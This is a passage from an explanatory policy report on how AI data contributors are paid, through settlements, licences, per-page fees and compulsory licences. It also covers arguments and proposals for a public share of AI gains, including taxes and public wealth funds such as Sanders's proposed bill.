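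An independent audit protects contributors against false records and invented scores. Yet Keating and colleagues gave their auditor control over the data and the method, and access to the model users would see, and the contributing authors' pay still fell. The auditor would also need to control the test the scores depend on. *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* (2026) examines how noise in the test data or a different mix of borderline cases can change the value of the same training data. *Benchmarking Robust Aggregation in Decentralized Gradient Marketplaces* (2025) adds that even tamper-proof hardware will compute a rigged valuation if the buyer supplies a biased reference. An auditor could instead draw the test from customers' requests after training. Scoring saved versions of the model from before the final stages of training might also make Keating's method of lowering pay less effective,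 but Keating and colleagues leave defences to future work.

Flat rates remove the reward for manipulating scores, because payment does not depend on them. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, recommend fixed fees for a different reason, which is that royalties based on noisy scores expose musicians to risk. Their benchmark for the royalty rate is

ρ = I / α,

where I measures how well the score tracks a catalogue's true contribution and α measures how much the musician dislikes risk. If signal and noise are equally large, I is 0.5, so a musician with an α of 2 would have a royalty rate of 0.25 and receive the rest as a fixed fee. A platform that cared only about profit would offer no royalty at all in this model, since it would have to pay musicians extra for accepting the risk.

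Zhang and colleagues compared attribution scores for 22 music catalogues with the effect of leaving each catalogue out of the training data. For 6 of the 22, one method's scores tended to move in the opposite direction from the true contribution. They also found that two methods could rank creators similarly but give scores that differed by orders of magnitude, so a musician's income could depend more on the choice of method than on the music. Fixed fees were better for nearly all the creators.

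Flat rates still require someone to set the rate and decide what it applies to. In the model by Zhang and colleagues, the fixed fee depends on what a musician could earn without licensing, and those earnings fall as AI music improves. Paying a flat rate per song or per word encourages contributors to submit filler, while paying per person encourages them to register under false names. The arrangement that is hardest to game is probably to set aside a fixed percentage of revenue, remove duplicates, and divide the money at flat rates among contributors with verified identities. The developer could not reduce its bill by adjusting the model, and contributors would gain nothing by making their data look more influential. But an author whose work greatly improved the model would be paid at the same rate as one whose work made no difference.

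## How are data contributors paid today?

The largest known payment that an AI company has agreed to make to authors is a flat rate per book. Other companies buy whole archives for a lump sum, pay a fraction of a cent for each page their software reads, or pay based on an estimate of how much a page contributed to an answer. Some governments want to set the terms by law. Most of these rules don't measure what a work added to a model.

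### A flat payment for each book

Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for using pirated copies of books. In June 2025 a federal judge, William Alsup, ruled that training AI on legally acquired books was fair use, the exception in US copyright law that permits some copying without permission. He found that downloading books from pirate websites was not fair use, and he let the three authors represent everyone with rights in certain books that Anthropic had taken from two pirate libraries. This larger group could sue only over the piracy, according to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*.

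US courts can award up to $150,000 for each infringed work, so Anthropic faced a theoretical liability of more than $70 billion, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and a judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026.

The settlement covers 482,460 books, which comes to about $3,109 each before costs. Lawyers and administrators take about $122 million. However, rightsholders claimed only 91.3 per cent of the books, and the money for the rest goes to those who claimed. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* puts the resulting payment at about $3,127 per claimed book. If a trade publisher still holds the rights, the default is an equal split, which leaves the author with about $1,564.

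Payments from the Anthropic copyright settlement have begun. The official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, scheduled the first round for the week of 23 November 2026. *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Verge that the novelist Courtney Milan had received her payment by 26 November. The first instalment is $2,203.56 a book, about 70 per cent of the total. This matches the share of the $1.5 billion settlement that Anthropic was due to have paid in by then, which was $1.05 billion. The last $450 million is now due around 19 December, because the company's IPO brought the deadline forward. Rightsholders who disagree about how to split a payment will be paid later.

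The $3,000 per book in Anthropic's copyright settlement reflects legal risk. It is about four times the $750 minimum that US law sets for ordinary infringement, and about 2 per cent of the maximum. The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that none of the pirated files were in the training data of any language model it released commercially. If so, these copies added nothing to those models, and $3,000 is not the market price of a book as training data. Anthropic also did not buy a licence. Authors gave up only their claims over acquisition and copying up to 25 August 2025, and they can still sue over anything Claude writes.

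A flat rate is fairly cheap to administer because nobody has to estimate any book's influence. The court set aside $18.2 million for administration, or about $41 per claimed book. Most of the work is establishing who owns what. A court-appointed special master will settle disputes that authors and publishers cannot resolve themselves.

The rule excludes many authors. To qualify, a book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent. Its copyright also had to be registered in the United States within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded the book or within three months of publication. The three authors accused Anthropic of downloading more than seven million books. The list of eligible books is about 7 per cent as long, although the seven million may include many duplicates. Some authors missed out only because their publisher had failed to register the book, and Macmillan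 has offered to compensate its authors for this.

Publishers receive a large part of the money. Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the list, and its half of the payments would be worth about $21 million. A publisher can give up its share, as Wizards of the Coast did when it passed about $1.2 million on to the writers of some 400 *Dungeons & Dragons* books.

Authors have done better from at least one voluntary deal than from the Anthropic settlement. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list a licence for HarperCollins books at $5,000 a title, also split equally with the publisher, so each author receives $2,500. The whole settlement equals about eight days of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter 2026 pace.

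### Lump sums for whole archives

Most of the deals AI companies have announced are with organisations that control a lot of material. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) lists 73 public deals. Of these, 26 involved news, and OpenAI was the buyer in 24. Only 16 had a public price, totalling $677.3 million, less than half of the Anthropic settlement.

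Six of the 73 deals mention a share for the people who created the data, and only one of the six has a public figure, $2,500. Jia and colleagues conclude that documented royalties round to zero. However, $2,500 is also what an author receives per book under the HarperCollins licence. If the figure comes from that deal, the total paid to authors could be many times larger. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas found a much higher proportion in their sample (7 of 24), perhaps because they counted fixed payments as well as shares of revenue.

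The other 57 prices are secret, which is a bigger problem. Any of those contracts might include generous royalties or none. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their sample also leans towards large, English-language and American deals. The study is therefore strong evidence that contributors cannot find out what their work sold for, but weaker evidence about what they received.

Jia and colleagues blame three faults in the market:

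- **Missing provenance.** Records of who made a piece of data, and on what terms others may use it, get lost as people copy it. An audit they cite covered more than 1,800 datasets and found that over 70 per cent lacked licence information.
- **Unequal bargaining power.** Platforms write terms of service that let them sell what their users post, and then negotiate with AI companies on their own behalf.
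- **Poor price discovery.** Buyers pay a fixed sum that does not depend on how much they later use the data or earn from it.

They argue that each fault makes the others worse. People who cannot prove what they contributed bargain badly and accept a one-time payment, which leaves them no reason to keep better records.

Reddit's example suggests that bargaining power matters most in determining whether contributors are paid, at least on platforms. By early 2024 Reddit had made $203 million from data licences and paid nothing to the volunteers who wrote the posts. It knows which account wrote each post, so missing records cannot be the reason. Better tracking would have helped those volunteers only if they had also had some way to refuse the use of their posts. Jia and colleagues propose a marketplace that would match datasets to tasks, record where data came from and divide the proceeds by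 estimated contribution, but they have not built or tested one.

A lump sum protects the seller if AI companies do badly, but gives it no share of their growth. At OpenAI's recent rate of growth, a fixed annual fee that started at 1 per cent of its revenue would equal about a third of 1 per cent of revenue a year later.

Few publishers can get a direct deal. *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026) reports that these deals are worth up to $50 million a year but go mostly to the largest groups. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* reports that publishers negotiate without knowing how often AI systems use their content. Publishers with deals at first received many more visits from AI products than those without, but this advantage had almost disappeared by the end of 2025.

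### Payment for pages that an AI system reads

Smaller sites can instead charge for access. In 2025, Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, began testing a service that lets websites charge AI crawlers a flat price for each page they request. Rijo reports rates as low as $0.001 a page. At that price, a site would need 50 billion page requests a year to earn as much as the largest direct deals. The site earns the same amount per request whether or not the page turns out to be useful.

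Parallel, an AI-agent search startup run by former Twitter chief executive Parag Agrawal, tries to pay sources for their usefulness instead. In May 2026 it launched Index, which estimates each source's Shapley value when an agent uses it. According to Parallel (2026), a source earns more if it is hard to replace or contributes to more valuable work. Any site owner can look up which queries their pages help answer, how often agents refer to them and how distinctive their contribution is.

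The first participants included The Atlantic and PR Newswire, data companies such as PitchBook and ZoomInfo, and the writers of several independent newsletters. Fortune, which is a member, reports that Index initially covers only agents that use Parallel's own tools. Neither Parallel's announcement nor Fortune's report gives payout figures or mentions an independent check of the estimates. Parallel also does not say how much of its revenue it will share, and a source with a high Shapley value could still earn very little if the pool is small. Index pays only for pages that agents look up, so it does not pay people for writing that a model learned from during training.

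More is known about payouts from a similar scheme at Google, the "AI contribution pilot", which pays websites whose pages contribute significantly to answers in Google's search engine and Gemini app. *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) describes a dashboard that shows each publisher a monthly sum without explaining how Google calculated it. A page earns money only if it shapes the text while the model is writing, not if it merely confirms a fact or Google links to it afterwards.

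Google pays about 100 publishers for AI Overviews, according to The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews*. One publisher that joined early earns more than $1 million a year, and one that joined later has received about $50,000 to $60,000 so far. Several smaller sites have received less than $1,000 over several months. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google pays about 100 publishers for AI answers, some under $1,000* that the payments are less than 0.1 per cent of advertising revenue for several small and midsize sites.

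Sites about niche subjects such as anime and gaming tend to earn more. Google may be rewarding pages that are hard to replace, but outsiders can't confirm this without seeing the payment formula. Some large publishers have refused to join, hoping for a better offer. Small publishers have much less influence over the terms, because Google can usually find another page on the same subject.

Other schemes pay a stated percentage of revenue. In August 2025 the AI search company Perplexity announced a subscription that would give publishers 80 per cent of the subscription revenue, with an initial pool of $42.5 million. The following month the Swedish music society STIM launched a licence for companies that train AI on its members' songs. The licence combines fees with a share of revenue and requires software that traces generated music to the songs that influenced it. Independent musicians who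 sell their tracks for training at a flat rate receive between €0.30 and €2 a track, according to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas. A songwriter in a scheme like STIM's could earn more if the AI product succeeds, but takes on the kind of risk that led Zhang and colleagues to recommend fixed fees.

### Payment set by law

A compulsory licence lets developers use protected works without permission, for a price set by law or by an official body. India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed one in December 2025. Developers could train on any work they had lawful access to, and rightsholders could not refuse. Once developers began to earn money from their models, they would pay a percentage of their worldwide revenue to a central collecting body, at a rate set by a government-appointed committee. At their late-2026 pace, 1 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue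 is about $1.1 billion a year.

Such a licence would reach many people who could never negotiate for themselves, and charging a percentage of worldwide revenue would remove the incentive to train in another country. But contributors would lose the right to refuse and have to accept whatever rate the committee chose. The collecting body would also still have to decide how to divide the money among millions of people.

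In December 2024, Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill that would require developers to pay for protected works used in commercial systems and allow rightsholders to refuse such use. The bill also needed the approval of the Chamber of Deputies. The European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for data mining unless the owner has opted out. It gives owners who don't opt out no right to payment. Those who do gain some bargaining power, but perhaps not much, since most opt-outs mattered little in the experiment by Fan and colleagues.

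A non-binding European Parliament resolution in early 2026 called for fair payment to rightsholders but rejected a global licence that would let developers train models for a flat fee. Under a levy, nobody would have to prove that a developer had used a particular work. Many EU countries already charge a levy on devices that can make private copies, and pass the money to artists through collecting societies.

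Under a collective licence, one organisation negotiates for many copyright owners, who usually join by choice. The UK's Copyright Licensing Agency announced plans for one in April 2025, for authors and publishers too small to make their own deals with AI companies. GEMA, the German music society, proposed a licence in 2024 that would cost AI music companies 30 per cent of their net income. A society that represents most of a country's songwriters has some of the bargaining power of the two archives that formed a union. But a voluntary licence is worth little if developers can lawfully train without one.

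### How court rulings affect the price

The payment contributors can demand depends on what would happen if they refused. In the earlier example, the union of two archives received 40 when the lab needed its consent and nothing when the law allowed the lab to train without it. If both sides think a court is equally likely to rule either way, the union can expect 20 by waiting for the decision, so it should accept no less than that, leaving aside legal costs. If a new judgment in another case raises its chance of winning to 75 per cent, this minimum rises to 30, although the data has not changed. An author who cannot wait several years for a judgment would have to settle for less.

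The damages a court might award also affect the price. American law provides statutory damages, which do not require proof of loss, only for works registered in time. This is why registration determined who could join the Anthropic settlement. Authors whose books are unregistered can still sue, but they pose much less financial risk to a developer.

US courts have not settled whether developers need permission to train on copyrighted work, Williams reported in November in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). Judge Alsup's ruling that training was fair use applied only to the three authors who brought the case. In the same month as Alsup's ruling, another California judge ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, largely because the authors offered too little evidence that Meta's models harmed the market for their books. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to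 Case Records* notes that both decisions depended on the evidence before the court, so other authors may still win.

The first decision from an appeals court strengthened the bargaining position of some contributors. Ross Intelligence had trained a legal search tool on headnotes (short summaries of the points of law in a judgment) from Westlaw, a rival service owned by Thomson Reuters. On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that copyright protected 2,243 of the headnotes and that Ross had not made fair use of them. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) argues that the judges cared less about the technology than about its purpose, which was to compete with Westlaw.

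Writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rightsholders, Madigan (2026) argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the reasoning threatens chatbot makers. The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The ruling also does not bind federal courts in California, where authors sued Anthropic and Meta. For now, it probably helps data contributors most where an AI product replaces the work it learned from, which a legal publisher can argue more easily than someone who wrote a few forum posts.

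European decisions differ too. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised German song lyrics and could reproduce them. The ruling strengthened the negotiating position of GEMA, which had brought the case. In the same month, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because the model did not store them. Getty had dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training had taken place in the UK. A contributor's bargaining position can therefore depend on where a developer trained its model and whether the model can reproduce the work.

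These rules for paying contributors can be compared by what they cost to run and whom they miss:

| Rule | Who is paid | Basis of payment | Cost to run | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat payment per work (Anthropic settlement) | Authors and publishers of eligible books | Owning rights in a listed book | About $41 a book for administration, plus legal fees | Authors of unregistered books |
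| Lump-sum licence | Large publishers and platforms | Bargaining | Low once the parties sign | Small publishers and most individual writers |
| Price per page (Cloudflare) | Website owners | Number of requests from crawlers | Low | People whose work developers have already copied |
| Estimated contribution (Index, Google's pilot) | Participating websites | Estimated effect on an answer or task | Higher, because someone must score each source and check the scores | Sites outside the scheme and authors of training data |
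| Revenue share with attribution (STIM) | Songwriters in the society | Revenue, divided partly by traced influence | High, because it needs tracing software and audits | Musicians who belong to no participating society |
| Compulsory licence (India's proposal) | Rightsholders whom the collecting body can identify | Percentage of revenue set by a committee | High at first, because it needs a register of owners | Contributors without copyright, such as people who only rate answers |

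## Why should the public have a share at all?

Copyright owners can sue an AI company or sell it a licence, but most people own nothing that a developer needs to buy. They benefit from the ordinary taxes that AI companies and their employees pay. Those who think the public should get more argue that it helped to create the gains from AI, that it bears some of the costs, or that a government could take part of the profit without discouraging useful work.

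### A common inheritance

Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer who won the Nobel prize in economics, thought that people in rich countries owe most of their income to knowledge they did not create. In *A Basic Income for All*, he attributes the enormous gap between average incomes in rich and poor countries mainly to social capital, and argues that laziness cannot explain it. By social capital he means privileged social connections and stored knowledge, such as technology and skill in running organisations.

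Simon estimates that social capital produces about 90 per cent of income in countries like the United States, which could justify a flat income tax of 90 per cent. He suggests that 70 per cent would be enough, with half the revenue paying for all government programmes and the other half giving every inhabitant about $8,000 a year. Earners would keep 30 per cent of their income, three times the share he guesses they earned themselves.

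Alperovitz and Daly (2008) make a similar case at book length in *Unjust Deserts*. In an interview with Lardner, also titled *Unjust Deserts*, they cite the economist Robert Solow, who found that extra capital and labour explained less than 13 per cent of American growth in the first half of the twentieth century and attributed the rest to technical progress, broadly defined. They also note that inventors often have the same idea at the same time. Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer and Bell's rival, Elisha Gray, filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876. The world would have had telephones even if Bell had never lived, but both men needed the knowledge they had inherited to invent one.

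Simon's 90 per cent is probably too high. Suppose people earn 100 with their inherited knowledge and 10 without it. Their income would fall by 90 without the knowledge, but the knowledge would produce nothing without people to use it. Crediting each side with everything that would be lost without it counts the same money twice, as it did with the lab and the two archives. The Shapley value would credit the inheritance with 45 and the people with 55. Solow's figure doesn't show how much income to credit to the inheritance either, because it measures growth, not income, and includes everything that his other two inputs failed to explain.

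Sternberg (2010), in *The Knowledge Inheritance Theory Of Distributive Justice*, objects that Alperovitz and Daly greatly undervalue individual intellectual work. Knowledge that is open to everyone cannot explain why one company succeeded and another failed. It also gives no lab an advantage over its rivals, so competition should pass its value to customers through lower prices. On this view, the public already receives its inheritance as users. The survey estimate of $172 billion a year for American users and Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep about 2 per cent support this objection.

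However, users are only part of the public, and a minority of enthusiasts accounted for most of the value in that survey. A cheaper chatbot doesn't replace the income of a freelancer who has lost her customers. Competition also has to be strong to pass the value of shared knowledge on to users. The inheritance argument is therefore stronger against profits protected by market power than against those of a company that many others could replace.

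Another objection, from Watson's (2009) review of *Unjust Deserts*, is that if past generations created the wealth, they have a claim to it and today's citizens do not. Daly's comparison with a rich heir suggests a reply. Few people think an heir deserves a fortune that someone else made, and a company that profits from inherited knowledge did not make that knowledge either. This weakens the company's claim but does not establish that the public has a better one.

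### Public research and untraceable contributions

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in June 2026 that would give the public half the stock of the largest AI companies. He argued that AI rests on publicly generated knowledge (Tilo, 2026, *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*). Governments do pay for much of the basic science. Daly adds that most early programming languages had government support, although one of his two examples, Fortran, came from IBM.

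If private investors had funded the AI research that governments paid for, they would expect a share of the profits. But governments usually let anyone use the results for free, and a company that accepted those terms can fairly object to being charged later. A government could avoid this objection by attaching conditions to future grants, data or computing time. That would be fairer than a retrospective charge, though it would bring in nothing for research already published.

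Equal Right, a group that campaigns for a universal basic income, argues in *How an AI Commons Fund can deliver UBI for All* that billions of people contributed writing that trained the models, and that most of them were neither asked nor paid. In the earlier example with a million contributors, each person added almost nothing, but together they accounted for all of the model's earnings. If a developer owes the contributors something but nobody can calculate their individual shares, a payment to the public could replace millions of tiny royalties.

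This substitute is imperfect because the contributors and the public are different groups. Some citizens have never written anything online, and many contributors live abroad. A developer could also pay twice for the same book, once to its author and once to the public, unless the scheme deducted royalties from the public payment.

### Does everyone deserve an equal share?

Daly concludes that the benefits of inherited knowledge should be shared more equally because no individual created that knowledge. This conclusion needs a further premise about how to divide things that nobody made. One such premise is that they should be divided equally, but someone who gives priority to the worst off could accept everything Daly says about knowledge and still want to give all the money to the poorest. Alperovitz and Daly do not call for identical payments to everyone. One of their suggestions is an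 annual wealth tax of 2 per cent on the richest 5 per cent of households to replace student loans with grants.

Ignorance about who contributed what could also justify equal shares, but only among people whose contributions seem similar. If three people produced $90 together and nobody knows how much each contributed, $30 each is a reasonable guess. If records show that one of them did nothing, the best guess is $45 for each of the other two. Similarly, nobody can measure the value of one forum post to a large model, but it is easy to distinguish someone who wrote thousands of posts from someone who wrote none. Ignorance therefore doesn't justify equal payments to all citizens.

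A firmer basis for a public share is that citizens own public property equally, just as they have one vote each. That would include children and people without internet access. But the size of anyone's payment would then not depend on what they contributed. The argument also applies equally to money the state collects from banks or shoe shops, so advocates would still need a separate reason to take more from AI companies than from others. And it covers only a country's own citizens, although the knowledge and training data behind AI came from all over the world.

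### Compensation for lost work and imposed risks

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, defend compensation for workers by imagining a perfect insurance market. People would buy insurance before knowing whether they would become innovators or workers. If a new technology then cut wages, the winners would pay the losers under contracts both had chosen. No such market exists, partly because nobody could write a contract about AI before anyone had conceived of it. On this view, taxing the winners to compensate the losers does what such a market would have done.

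Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge that full insurance would leave innovators little reason to make an effort. Their reasoning applies to any technology that lowers wages, so it supports a general safety net at least as well as it does a special payment from AI companies.

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) examines who could compensate workers who lose income because of AI. In its model, AI lowers the wages of workers it can replace, such as translators and routine coders, while pay for the engineers who build it rises faster than the economy grows. The economy gains enough for the winners to compensate the losers. If one company has a monopoly on AI, its profits are at first too small to cover the workers' losses, so the government must also tax the engineers. Later, when AI is more productive, a tax on the company's profits is enough.

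In Jackson and Kanik's model, if AI companies compete, there is no monopoly profit to tax and the engineers pay all of the tax. The tax rate needed to preserve the losers' old standard of living rises at first and then falls, because the engineers become so much richer. The rate needed to give all workers an equal share in the gains keeps rising. But Jackson and Kanik assume that people work the same amount however heavily they are taxed, which understates the cost of redistribution.

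AI can also impose costs on people who neither build it nor compete with it. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, describe an electricity company in Ohio that told households to expect a $27 increase in their bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. Ohio now makes large data centres pay for at least 85 per cent of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. A rule like this protects other electricity customers more directly than a national dividend would.

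Everyone bears the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI, so this risk provides the strongest compensation argument for paying everyone, including people abroad. But a flat payment would not make AI safer, and nobody knows how to price such a risk. A tax on the most dangerous activities might at least discourage them. Faivre and Cen also warn that some harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, may be poor candidates for taxation.

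### Taxing rent without discouraging effort

The economist Henry George argued in *Progress and Poverty* (1879) for taxing the value of land. Landowners grow richer as a city expands around them, even if they do nothing. Batt (2008), in a review of *Unjust Deserts*, notes that George and his followers call this gain the "unearned increment". A tax on the value of bare land cannot reduce the amount of land, so it takes the owner's rent without discouraging anyone's work.

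Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, extend this reasoning to monopoly profits and to scarce things such as radio spectrum and datasets nobody can replicate. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that if machines could do all human work and people could keep building more of them, the gains would eventually go to the owners of whatever remained scarce. A government could compensate workers by taxing those scarce things without reducing their supply.

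A lab's lead over its rivals is harder to classify, because someone had to invest in creating it. Korinek and Lockwood distinguish true rent, which is excess profit that investors can expect before they commit their money, from quasi-rent, which looks like excess profit afterwards but rewards an earlier risk. Suppose ten labs with equal chances each spend $10 billion on a race that only one can win, and the winner earns $120 billion. Each lab can expect to earn $12 billion on average, so its true rent is $2 billion. Afterwards, the winner appears to have made $110 billion in excess profit.

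| Tax | Expected gain for each lab | What the government collects |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2 billion | Nothing |
| 50 per cent of the winner's profit | −$3.5 billion | Nothing, because no lab enters the race |
| 50 per cent of the winner's revenue, with half of every lab's spending refunded | $1 billion | $10 billion in total |

The refund works because the government shares the losses as well as the gains. Korinek and Lockwood consider this kind of tax sound in theory but hard to put into practice, because a government would have to send billions of dollars to labs that had failed.

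Supporters of a large public share often reply that the rich don't need such large rewards. Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that Bill Gates would have behaved very differently if he had known in advance that the government would take half of his returns above $10 billion. This is plausible for a founder, but AI companies also depend on outside investors, who can put their money elsewhere. If a levy drove them away in the earlier example of the $100 task, the user would lose her $80 gain. A heavy tax is therefore safest when the government announces it in advance and applies it only to returns well above what investors need.

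The rent argument shows that some taxes do little economic damage, but it doesn't show that the public has earned the money. George's case for taxing land was stronger because nobody made the land.

### Are existing taxes enough?

If AI companies become extremely profitable, they will owe more corporation tax without any new law. Korinek and Lockwood point out that companies can usually deduct interest and the falling value of their equipment, so the tax already spares much of the ordinary return on investment and falls mainly on profits above it. Shareholders also pay tax on dividends and on gains when they sell.

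A tax on company profits may not help countries that buy their AI from abroad. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), a study of the United Kingdom, finds that ordinary corporation tax would reach almost none of the rent from AI, because companies would pay it to foreign owners as a deductible licence fee. For example, if AI earned a British company an extra £100 and the licence cost £90, Britain could tax only £10. The study recommends a levy on AI revenue instead, which is harder to avoid but would also fall on companies that make a loss.

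Governments rely heavily on taxing wages. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that if AI took over nearly all work, the maximum revenue from labour taxes would shrink towards zero as a share of the economy. They favour taxing mainly consumption, including AI services that people buy for themselves, but not the chips and robots that businesses use in production. If AI systems themselves eventually absorbed much of the economy's output, governments would have to tax AI capital directly, at about 4 per cent a year in a simple version of their model. Korinek and Lockwood disclose that Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council and that the company had no input into the paper.

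Korinek and Lockwood also favour early public shareholdings as insurance. The shares would pay little if AI fell short of expectations and a great deal if it transformed the economy, which is when tax revenue from wages would be falling. This practical case for public ownership does not depend on who created the gains, but it leaves open how the government should acquire the shares. Korinek and Lockwood regard a surprise tax on existing wealth as efficient in theory but impractical, partly because investors would fear further expropriation.

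### What Americans tell pollsters

Many Americans like the idea of a public stake. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 adults about legislation to make AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public". Of the half who read that "a Senator" had proposed it, 69 per cent were in favour, compared with 64 per cent of those who saw Sanders's name. With about 845 people in each group, chance could explain the five-point difference. Even among Republicans who saw Sanders's name, 48 per cent were in favour.

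Support was broad but not very strong. In the version without Sanders's name, 21 per cent strongly supported the transfer and 48 per cent somewhat supported it. The choices did not include "don't know", and earlier questions covered job losses, weapons and loss of control over AI. The question also did not mention the objections reported in The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* (2026), such as property rights and the risk of deterring investment.

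In another poll that month, people ticked every policy on a list that they would ask policymakers to adopt. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports that taxing AI and paying the public a dividend was the most popular choice, but only 39.9 per cent ticked it. The two polls described different policies, so part of the gap may reflect a preference for shares over taxes. But people are also more likely to approve of a proposal presented alone than to pick it from a list. Neither poll covered what size of share would be fair.

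## What would the proposed public wealth funds pay, and who would control them?

A public wealth fund is a publicly owned investment fund whose returns go to citizens or public services. Politicians and AI companies proposed several in 2026, and most would hold shares in AI companies. A share entitles its owner to a fraction of any money the company pays its shareholders and usually to a vote on who runs the company. How much a fund can pay therefore depends on how many shares it gets and how it turns them into cash, and the public's influence over the companies depends on who casts the fund's votes.

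### How shares become money

A government can buy shares, accept them as a gift or take them as a tax. Buying them does little for the public at first. If the government borrowed $50 billion at 4.5 per cent to buy shares, the annual interest of $2.25 billion would use up most of a 5 per cent payout. Free shares transfer wealth from the existing owners. If a company with 100 shares issued another 100 to the government, the company would spend no cash, but anyone who had owned 1 per cent of it would then own half of 1 per cent.

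The fund then gets cash from dividends or from selling shares. Fast-growing companies often pay no dividends because they spend their money on expansion. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, expects AI companies to pay none "in any normal sense for a very long time" (Mueller, 2026, *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes*). If a fund owned half of a company and sold 5 per cent of its remaining shares each year, its stake would fall to about 30 per cent after ten years. Those shares might be worth more than the original stake, but the fund would have lost much of its voting power.

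### Proposals from the companies and the White House

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a set of ideas it calls early and exploratory. The fund would invest both in AI companies and in businesses that adopt AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. The proposal leaves policymakers and AI companies to work out where the fund's money would come from (quoted in Gardels, *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*). OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* also lists shifting taxes towards capital and gains from AI.

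Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has separately suggested filling such a fund with company shares. According to Gardels, companies above a certain valuation would give the fund shares worth 2.5 per cent of their market value every year. If the fund never sold any, it would own about 22 per cent of each company after ten years and half after about 28.

In July the Financial Times reported that Altman was floating a different idea, in which each leading AI company would give the US government 5 per cent of its equity (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*). Abdullahi (2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*) notes that this would raise regulatory conflicts. A gift of ordinary shares might also bring the government very little control. At OpenAI, for example, the nonprofit parent can sell its whole financial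 stake and still control the board (Fortune, 2026).

President Trump said on 5 June that he would meet AI companies to discuss giving Americans a stake in them. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that the administration had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, but that no legal mechanism existed for this plan. Fortune (2026) quotes Trump's prediction that "the public will become very rich".

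Trump's advisers disagreed about where the shares should go. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favoured Trump Accounts, the investment accounts that the government sets up for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. Mueller reports that by mid-June they had made no decision, and that executives at Microsoft and Meta had reacted coldly. At the end of July, Fortune (2026) was still asking who would choose the companies, where the money would come from and how the government would earn income from its shares.

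In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, briefly discusses universal capital accounts as one form of long-term support if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. Another is a universal basic income funded by taxes on relevant companies or on capital gains. Anthropic (2026) gives details of the accounts in a policy framework released with the essay. The framework would extend the existing children's accounts to young adults entering work and to workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, and eventually to all working-age adults. People could withdraw money for retraining or relocation, and the accounts could receive shares in AI companies.

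At present the accounts can hold only index funds. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* contrasts these with a stake in AI companies, although a fund that tracks the largest American companies already holds NVIDIA. Anthropic acknowledges that the accounts grow slowly and would not cushion people who lose their jobs soon. At 7 per cent a year, $1,000 becomes about $3,400 after 18 years but only $1,400 after five. The framework mentions AI sovereign wealth funds only as something to study in case unemployment exceeds its historical peaks. Anthropic's own commitments at the time, for research and a fellowship programme, came to $350 million, or about a dollar per American.

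The Labour MP Liam Byrne has argued for a British national fund. Britain could not easily require American developers to issue new shares to it, so the fund would probably have to buy most of its AI holdings at the market price. If it bought £10 billion of shares and paid out 5 per cent a year, each resident would receive about £7 a year, before deducting any interest on money borrowed to buy the shares.

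### What Sanders's bill would do

Senator Sanders's U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, is by far the most detailed plan. It would require every company with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI to issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury owned half the company. The requirement would apply to chip makers, data centres and advanced robotics companies, as well as developers whose models took at least 10²⁵ operations to train. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from their AI business. A company that handed over too few shares would face a penalty calculated as if the rate were 60 per cent.

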